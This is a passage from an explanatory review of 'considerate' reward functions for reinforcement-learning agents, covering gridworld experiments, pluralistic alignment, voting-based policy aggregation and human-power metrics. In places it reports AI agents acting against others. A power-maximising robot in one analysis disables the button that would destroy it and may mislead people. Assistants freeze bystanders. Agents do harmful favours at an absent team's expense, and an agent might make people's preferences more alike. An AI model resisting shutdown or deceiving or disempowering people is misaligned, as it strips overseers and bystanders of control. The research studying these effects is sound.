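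Another test compares the three ways of scoring the final state. Six agents each come in through their own door, play with a doll, leave it somewhere and go out the way they came. The acting agent's coefficient for the others is 10. With the expected-return score, it leaves the doll close to the majority of the agents. With the worst-case score, it picks the spot that minimizes the distance to the farthest agent. With the negative-change score, it puts the doll back where it was, because any other place would lengthen agent 6's walk and gains to the others do not count. A future task agent leaves the doll at its own door for its next visit, and an agent with the ordinary reward takes the doll away. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues got the same placements in the workshop version with a coefficient of 5.

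The doll test confirms that Q-learning finds the behaviour each formula implies. It gives no evidence about which formula people would prefer, and no people took part in any of these experiments.

### The coefficient as a budget

The mail-room test uses the options version of the reward. The acting agent has to take a key, collect a package from a locked mail room, and leave the key in one of three permitted places. Five other agents, A to E, may want a package later. Each is equally likely to be next, but some of them can't enter every room. The researchers wrote the initiation sets by hand, so the other agents needed no training.

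| Coefficient α₂ | Where the agent leaves the key | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | C and D (40%) |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C and D (80%) |
| 25 | Common area | Everyone (100%) |

The reward for leaving the key in a given place is α₂ times the share of agents who can reach it. Moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 raises that share by 0.4. When α₂ is 1, the move is worth 0.4 of a step, so the agent won't take an extra step for it. When α₂ is 5, it is worth two steps, and the agent makes the move. Moving the key from Room 2 to the common area raises the share by another 0.2, because agent E can then reach it. That is worth one step when α₂ is 5 and five steps when it is 25. The agent's choices imply that Room 2 takes one or two more steps than Room 1, and that the common area takes between one and five more than Room 2.

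The acting agent therefore puts its limited effort into giving the largest group access first. At a coefficient of 5, it leaves agent E with no use of the mail room to save itself at most a few steps, because E is only one of five possible successors. An agent with unusual restrictions takes the most effort to include and is the last to benefit under this reward.

### Bystanders to an assistant

The Toronto experiments use only a few layouts, each designed to illustrate a point, so they can't show how often an agent harms others in layouts that weren't designed to produce harm. Yang and colleagues at the University of Washington measured this for assistants that serve one user, in a paper first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, places a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander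 walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. The assistant's training reward covers only the user.

The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant.

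| What the assistant can do | Maximise user's empowerment | Infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Making the assistant more capable did not always increase harm. The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could move only adjacent boxes, but very different results when it could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements make it harder for the goal-inferring assistant to identify the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes this noise. The other assistant computes the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has less to gain from stopping those movements.

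The reference assistant acts at random, which affects what counts as harm. In one layout, the bystander begins in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box alone because moving it would not help the user. A random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free the bystander. The trained assistant therefore counts as disempowering, although the bystander is no worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. The percentages would probably be different if the reference assistant did nothing.

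Yang and colleagues then tested a remedy on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which an agent has to pick up a key before it can enter its goal. They trained an assistant to maximise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. Adding the bystander to the objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

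This objective is related to the considerate reward, but the study did not test the Toronto method. The objective adds up empowerment at every step and uses no value functions, so the assistant needs to know only which actions the bystander can take, not what the bystander wants. Still, the result suggests that the trade-off in Craft-World was not specific to one map. It also shows that equal weights can leave a bystander unprotected, since they brought no measurable improvement in almost half of the affected layouts.

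### Later uses and neighbouring work

The Toronto group applied the reward again in its 2023 work on side effects that change what people know. Klassen and colleagues compared three robots in five kitchen tests, with a coefficient of 4.01 for the person who comes next. One robot had the ordinary reward. Another had the considerate reward but assumed the person could see everything, including inside closed cupboards. The third accounted for what the person could actually observe, and it placed no extra burden on the person in any test.

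The person lost 7 points when the ordinary robot moved the dishes, 10 when it knocked over the wet-floor sign, and 8 when it left a cupboard open. In the last case, the person saw food in the cupboard, ate it without knowing it had expired, and fell ill. The robot that assumed full sight did just as badly with the sign and the cupboard.

In one of the five tests, the researchers gave the robot a wrong idea of the person. The robot expected someone who would search a second cupboard if the first was empty, but the person gave up after one. The ordinary robot made this person's task impossible. The considerate robot had put everything back in its original place, which suited both kinds of person, so its mistake did no harm. In all five tests, the person was a set of rules that the researchers wrote by hand.

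Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer a rival method in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. They object that the Toronto approach needs rewards from others, which are hard to obtain in practice. Their agent learns Q-values for a set of random reward functions from its own experience. It then applies these values to the other person's position to estimate whether an action would leave that person better or worse off. A second term penalises damage to the environment. They tested the method with a neural network in a small grid based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child.

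When an empty vat stood on the direct route to the goal, an agent with the ordinary reward left it intact in 4 per cent of episodes, while the new agent did so in 99 per cent. When a person was trapped in a vat away from the route, the ordinary agent never rescued them, while the new agent did so in 99.8 per cent of episodes. An agent with the damage penalty but no term for other people left the person in the vat.

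The method relies on a similarity between the agent and the person. A vat can trap the agent too, and Tong and colleagues describe this shared experience as a basis for empathy. In the Peanut kitchen, a robot without an allergy would have no such experience.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the considerate reward outside gridworlds or with a language model, but research on language-model agents has addressed related problems. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel these agents will use to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. This measurement resembles a switching point in Craft-World, except that the researchers estimate how much the agent will give up for others instead of setting it.

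*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of "trap" favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. Part of this gain in safety came from helping less, since the share of favours granted also fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and requesters' success fell by the same amount. The researchers also tried automatic checks that reported errors caused by the agents' earlier edits. Their results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them.

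## The 2024 proposal: consideration as pluralistic alignment

In November 2024 the Toronto group presented the considerate reward again, this time as a way to serve people with different values. Alamdari and colleagues define a pluralistically aligned agent as one that pursues its own goals in a way that contributes, directly or indirectly, to maximising the collective's social welfare. Where other people gain welfare by reaching their goals, the agent should also try to ensure their agency, "in service of the social welfare of the collective".

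Under this definition, the agent does not have to conform to other people's preferences or to social norms. It will often do both, but the authors regard norms as useful tools or by-products. In their example, a kitchen robot cleans up right after cooking and leaves some milk for others because the next student would otherwise be worse off, not because the dormitory has a rule. By contrast, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had suggested earlier that year that AI systems should align with norms rather than with aggregated preferences.

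The definition does not specify what "social welfare" means, and not every version of the 2022 reward fits the definition. The negative-change score gives the robot no credit for helping anyone, so the robot has no reason to raise welfare above its starting level. Unequal caring coefficients can also reduce total welfare, as when the garden agent that weighted Alice at 10 built a fence whose losses exceeded its savings.

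### What changed from 2022

The 2024 paper recounts the 2022 method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who gave each person a separate caring coefficient and suggested rewarding the agent according to the worst-off person's return. Besides the definition, the 2024 paper adds three things. The designer can assign a coefficient to a subgroup as well as to a person. The designer can also use generalised Gini weights, which give more weight to people with lower expected returns. Finally, the members of a subgroup can vote on a collective value function.

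Subgroups need to be weighted carefully. If a group of thirty and a group of three have the same coefficient, and each group's value function is its members' average, each member of the small group counts ten times as much as each member of the large one. That could be deliberate, to protect a minority, or an accident of how the designer drew the groups.

### Pluralism in answers and in actions

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this field. They distinguish three kinds of pluralism, mainly for language models:

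- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a culture or a school of philosophy.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

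They also found signs that ordinary alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. On a set of opinion questions, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma model and those of people in Japan rose from 0.33 before this training to 0.51 after it, where 0 means identical distributions.

These definitions suit answers better than actions, because a model can list three opinions in one reply but a robot can leave the only large pot in just one place. Sorensen and colleagues believe that their definitions extend to actions, and they mention agents that adapt to each user and models that predict how drivers will behave. Neither example involves a single action whose outcome several people must share. Their "jury-pluralistic" benchmark comes closer. It takes each panel member's utility for a response and combines these utilities into one score, using a rule called a social welfare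 function. The considerate reward has the same structure but scores final states instead of responses.

The field still uses the three categories. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and sorted 29 of them by objective and by whose preferences count: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Because some works fell into more than one category, there were 38 placements, with 4 for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. None of the three objectives is to maximise a group's welfare. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish representing the range of people's preferences from combining those preferences into one target, which they accept can be useful when a system must choose an action. The Toronto proposal addresses that kind of choice.

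One of their warnings still applies to it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures would get the overall 50 per cent right but be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

### One uncertain person or several different people

The expected-return score can similarly hide how a choice affects some people. Suppose the robot can leave the kitchen either tidy or stocked. One value function gives −2 for tidy and −8 for stocked, another gives −12 for tidy and −8 for stocked, and each has a probability of one half. The expected return is −7 for tidy and −8 for stocked, so the robot tidies, although stocked scores higher under the second function.

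This is a reasonable gamble on Priya's behalf if the two value functions are guesses about what she, the only student involved, wants. But if they are the known value functions of Omar and Priya, Priya is certain to get −12 so that Omar can have −2. The robot acts identically in both cases because P(V) doesn't show whether a probability expresses doubt about one person or divides the weight among several. The worst-case score doesn't distinguish the cases either, so the robot chooses the stocked kitchen in both, which may be too cautious when only Priya is involved.

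The per-person version can separate the two cases, because it averages over the guesses about each person before combining the results across people. Suppose it combines them by maximin, which counts only the worst-off person. For Priya alone, the robot compares −7 with −8 and tidies. For Omar and Priya, it compares −12 with −8 and stocks the kitchen.

However, labelling the value functions by person does not by itself change the robot's choice. If the robot adds Omar's and Priya's returns with equal weights, it gets −14 and −16 and tidies again. Choosing differently requires unequal weights or a rule other than the sum.

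In the 2021 preprint's maximin formula, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues multiply each person's expected return by that person's caring coefficient before taking the minimum. A higher coefficient protects someone when returns are negative, because it makes them count as worse off, but when returns are positive it makes them count as better off, so the robot neglects the person the designer wanted to favour.

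### Sum, maximin and Gini weights

Suppose a robot can finish in state A, B or C. The table gives the returns that Lena, Omar and Priya can expect in each. The Gini column multiplies the lowest return in each row by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1.

| Final state | Lena | Omar | Priya | Sum | Maximin | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −12 | **−14** | −12 | −39 |
| B | −7 | −7 | −7 | −21 | **−7** | −42 |
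| C | −3 | −5 | −8 | −16 | −8 | **−37** |

The robot chooses a different state under each rule. The sum is highest in A, where Lena and Omar do very well and Priya is worse off as a result. Maximin selects B, although Lena and Omar together lose twelve points so that Priya can gain five. The Gini weights select C, where Priya does nearly as well as in B and the others do better. The sum (weights 1, 1, 1) and maximin (weights 1, 0, 0) are the extreme cases of such weights.

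A fixed caring coefficient could also lead to C. With a coefficient of 3 for Priya and 1 for the others, the totals are −38, −35 and −32. But this coefficient would still favour Priya in a kitchen where she was the best off. Gini weights depend on a person's rank in each outcome, so the largest weight always goes to whoever is worst off.

Multiplying all of Priya's returns by ten changes nothing about her life or her choices, since she still prefers B to C and C to A. But the sums become −122, −84 and −88, so the robot switches from A to B. Gini weights now also lead to B. Maximin still selects B, but only because Priya was already the worst off or level with the others in every state. If Lena's returns are multiplied by ten instead, maximin switches to A.

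### Whether one total can be pluralistic

All these rules produce one number for each final state, which the robot then maximises. Many value pluralists in philosophy hold that some values are incommensurable, meaning that people cannot trade one off against another. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that most of machine learning is incompatible with that view. The considerate reward is too. Suppose Priya keeps a pan free of pork for religious reasons. She may think that no amount of convenience to others could make up for someone frying bacon in it. Her value function still has to put a finite number on the loss, and if the rule is a sum, enough saved steps for other students will outweigh it.

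The Toronto group could partly reply to this. A robot has to leave the pan in some condition, so any method of choosing will favour somebody. Under maximin, gains to people who are better off cannot offset a loss to the worst-off person. Under the negative-change score, other students' gains do not count. The options version could protect Priya's ability to use the pan without assigning a value to her reasons.

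These replies restrict the trades but still allow some. Maximin protects Priya only while her return is the lowest, and in every version the robot weighs effects on others against its own reward. The method is pluralistic mainly in its inputs, since it can keep each person's values separate until the last step. The designer chooses how to combine those values, and the people affected have no say in it.

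The method also does not settle who those people are. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway to Pluralist Alignment*, an abstract on the NeurIPS conference website, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues refer to the people whom the agent "considers to be stakeholders of its environment". In the full paper, they write that defining pluralistic alignment for agents is complex and that their work does not resolve the challenge.

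### Rankings in place of utilities

Priya's scale raises the problem of units, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues conceded in 2021. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) explains why watching people doesn't solve it. If someone's rewards all double, their best policy stays the same, so nobody can tell from their behaviour which scale is right. The paper proposes using only each person's ranking of policies, as in an election.

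With 243 states and 6 actions, there are about 10¹⁸⁹ policies that always take the same action in the same state, which is too many to list. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy, including randomised ones, by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid called a polytope. A person's score for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies whose return for that person is no higher. A score of 0.9 means the policy does at least as well for that person as 90 per cent of all policies. Doubling the person's rewards doesn't change the score.

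Several voting rules then carry over:

- **Borda count:** choose the policy with the highest total score.
- **Approval:** each person approves every policy that scores above a threshold such as 0.9, and the policy with the most approvals wins.
- **Proportional veto core:** a group with 60 per cent of the people can block a policy if they all prefer slightly more than 40 per cent of the alternatives to it.
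- **Quantile fairness:** choose the policy whose lowest score from any person is as high as possible.

Under quantile fairness, some policy always scores at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, with everyone, however much they disagree. The proof uses Branko Grünbaum's theorem that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Each person's rewards define such a cut through the solid of policies, with the policies they like less on one side, so everyone prefers the policy at the centre of mass to at least that share of policies. This central policy does not depend on what people want, and a search will often find a much better one.

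In the experiment, an inspector could check one of five warehouses at a time. Each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor to put them on different scales. They measured inequality by the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximizing the sum of returns gave 0.44 and almost ignored one person. A rule that put the worst-off person first gave 0.29, while the Borda count and quantile fairness both gave about 0.02. The comparison somewhat favored the voting rules, because the researchers rescaled everyone's returns from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality, but the sum used the raw returns. They did not test a sum of rescaled returns.

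Rankings also discard important information about how much people care. In the table above, Lena and Omar rank A first and B last, while Priya ranks B first and A last. A Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points gives A 4 points, C 3 and B 2, so A wins whether Priya's −12 stands for a longer walk or an allergic reaction. Quantile fairness would favour C, everyone's second choice.

The method needs better algorithms to scale beyond thousands of people, states and actions. People might also misreport their preferences to get a better result. Alamdari and colleagues expect this to be hard if a system infers preferences from behaviour, since a person would have to act out the false preference.

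The 2024 proposal would use these voting methods inside subgroups, but it doesn't explain how to combine them with the considerate reward. The methods in *Policy Aggregation* produce a collective policy, but the considerate reward needs a collective value function, which assigns a number to each final state. Getting a value function from the policy requires choosing a reward function for the group, which raises the problem of scales again.

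### Capability in place of utility

Another response is to measure something that has a natural scale. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI system should increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from axioms. A goal is a set of world states that a person might want. A person's capability C for a goal g is, roughly, the probability that they would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. Capability lies between 0 and 1, so no "utility monster" with boundless utility can dominate the total.

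A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent is adjustable, and 2 is the suggested value. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because the measure favours reliable choices. Power across people is then

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

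where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. A bit taken from someone with little power costs more than a bit given to someone with a lot can repay.

At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can justify taking the other's last bit. The sum inside the logarithm starts at ½ + ½ = 1, and afterwards the loser's term alone is 1, so the total is higher however much the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection holds against gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each. With more people it can fail. At ξ = 1, raising two others from 1 bit to 3 outweighs the loss. To protect one person against a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

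This aggregation differs sharply from the options version of the considerate reward, which gave mail-room access to the largest group first and to agent E last. It would also give a bystander with little power more weight than the equal sum in Yang and colleagues' study does. So far the evidence for it is mostly theoretical. The 2025 paper tested the objective in a small gridworld, where the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way in all five training runs. That world had only one person in it, so the test could not show how the robot would divide power among several.

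The measure only partly solves the problem of scales. It gives every possible goal the same weight, so reaching a hospital counts no more than reaching a particular chair. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. If the list includes eight kinds of soup for Lena but only "soup" for Omar, Lena will seem to have more power. Heitzig and Potham warn that inaccurate sets of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

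The deeper difference between the Toronto proposal and Heitzig and Potham's is in why agency matters. In the 2024 Toronto definition, it matters because it serves welfare. Suppose a robot could cook Omar better dinners than he cooks himself, but only if it kept him out of the kitchen. If his value function depended only on the dinners, the considerate reward would favour locking him out. A robot that maximised his power, as Heitzig and Potham propose, would have a reason to leave the door open, since Omar might want to cook tonight. It would not need to know whether he did, because it is designed to form no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It would still need a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have.

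Making power the target has its own drawbacks. The robot would withhold a dangerous tool from someone likely to hurt themselves with it, since an injury would reduce their later power. It might mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helped them coordinate. In one analysis, it usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because its permanent loss would leave the people it helps with less power. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot does these things only when they increase total power by its own measure.

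### Taking turns

All these rules score one outcome at a time, but people who share a kitchen deal with one another every day. Suppose the robot could also finish in two variants of state A, in which Lena or Omar gets −12 instead of Priya. If it rotated among the three, each person would average about −4.7, better than the −7 they each get in B. Maximizing the sum gives the robot no reason to rotate, because the total is −14 each day whoever gets the −12.

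Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, use the term temporal pluralism for a system that reflects different people's values at different times. They relate it to distributional pluralism, since a model that matches the distribution of a population's answers will satisfy a group that makes up 20 per cent of that population about a fifth of the time. Leaving this to chance may not be enough when some occasions matter more than others, so they suggest looking at practices such as turn-taking and queuing.

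The proposal's example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the evaluation counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food. The score is the product of these counts, called Nash welfare. If each friend has a different favourite and gets it twice in the first ten dinners, the product is 2⁵ = 32. If two friends get all ten dinners, the score for those ten is 0, and it stays at 0 even if the others get the next ten. The timing of the evaluation therefore matters as much as the rule. The assistant could keep three friends waiting for weeks if it were checked only at the end, while a check after every dinner would give 0 whatever it did, because the first dinner can satisfy only one person.

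An agent that takes turns satisfying different people has to remember whose turn has passed. The considerate reward of 2022 depends only on the final state, so a robot that finds the kitchen in the same state each day will disappoint the same person each day, unless the state includes a record of past turns. Klassen and colleagues point to their earlier work on fairness, which gave a learning agent an explicit memory and handled some evaluations that depend on past events. They also note a risk that grows with time. People's preferences change, and an AI system can influence how they change. Because a group whose members want the same thing is easier to satisfy, an agent rewarded for satisfying everyone could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike.
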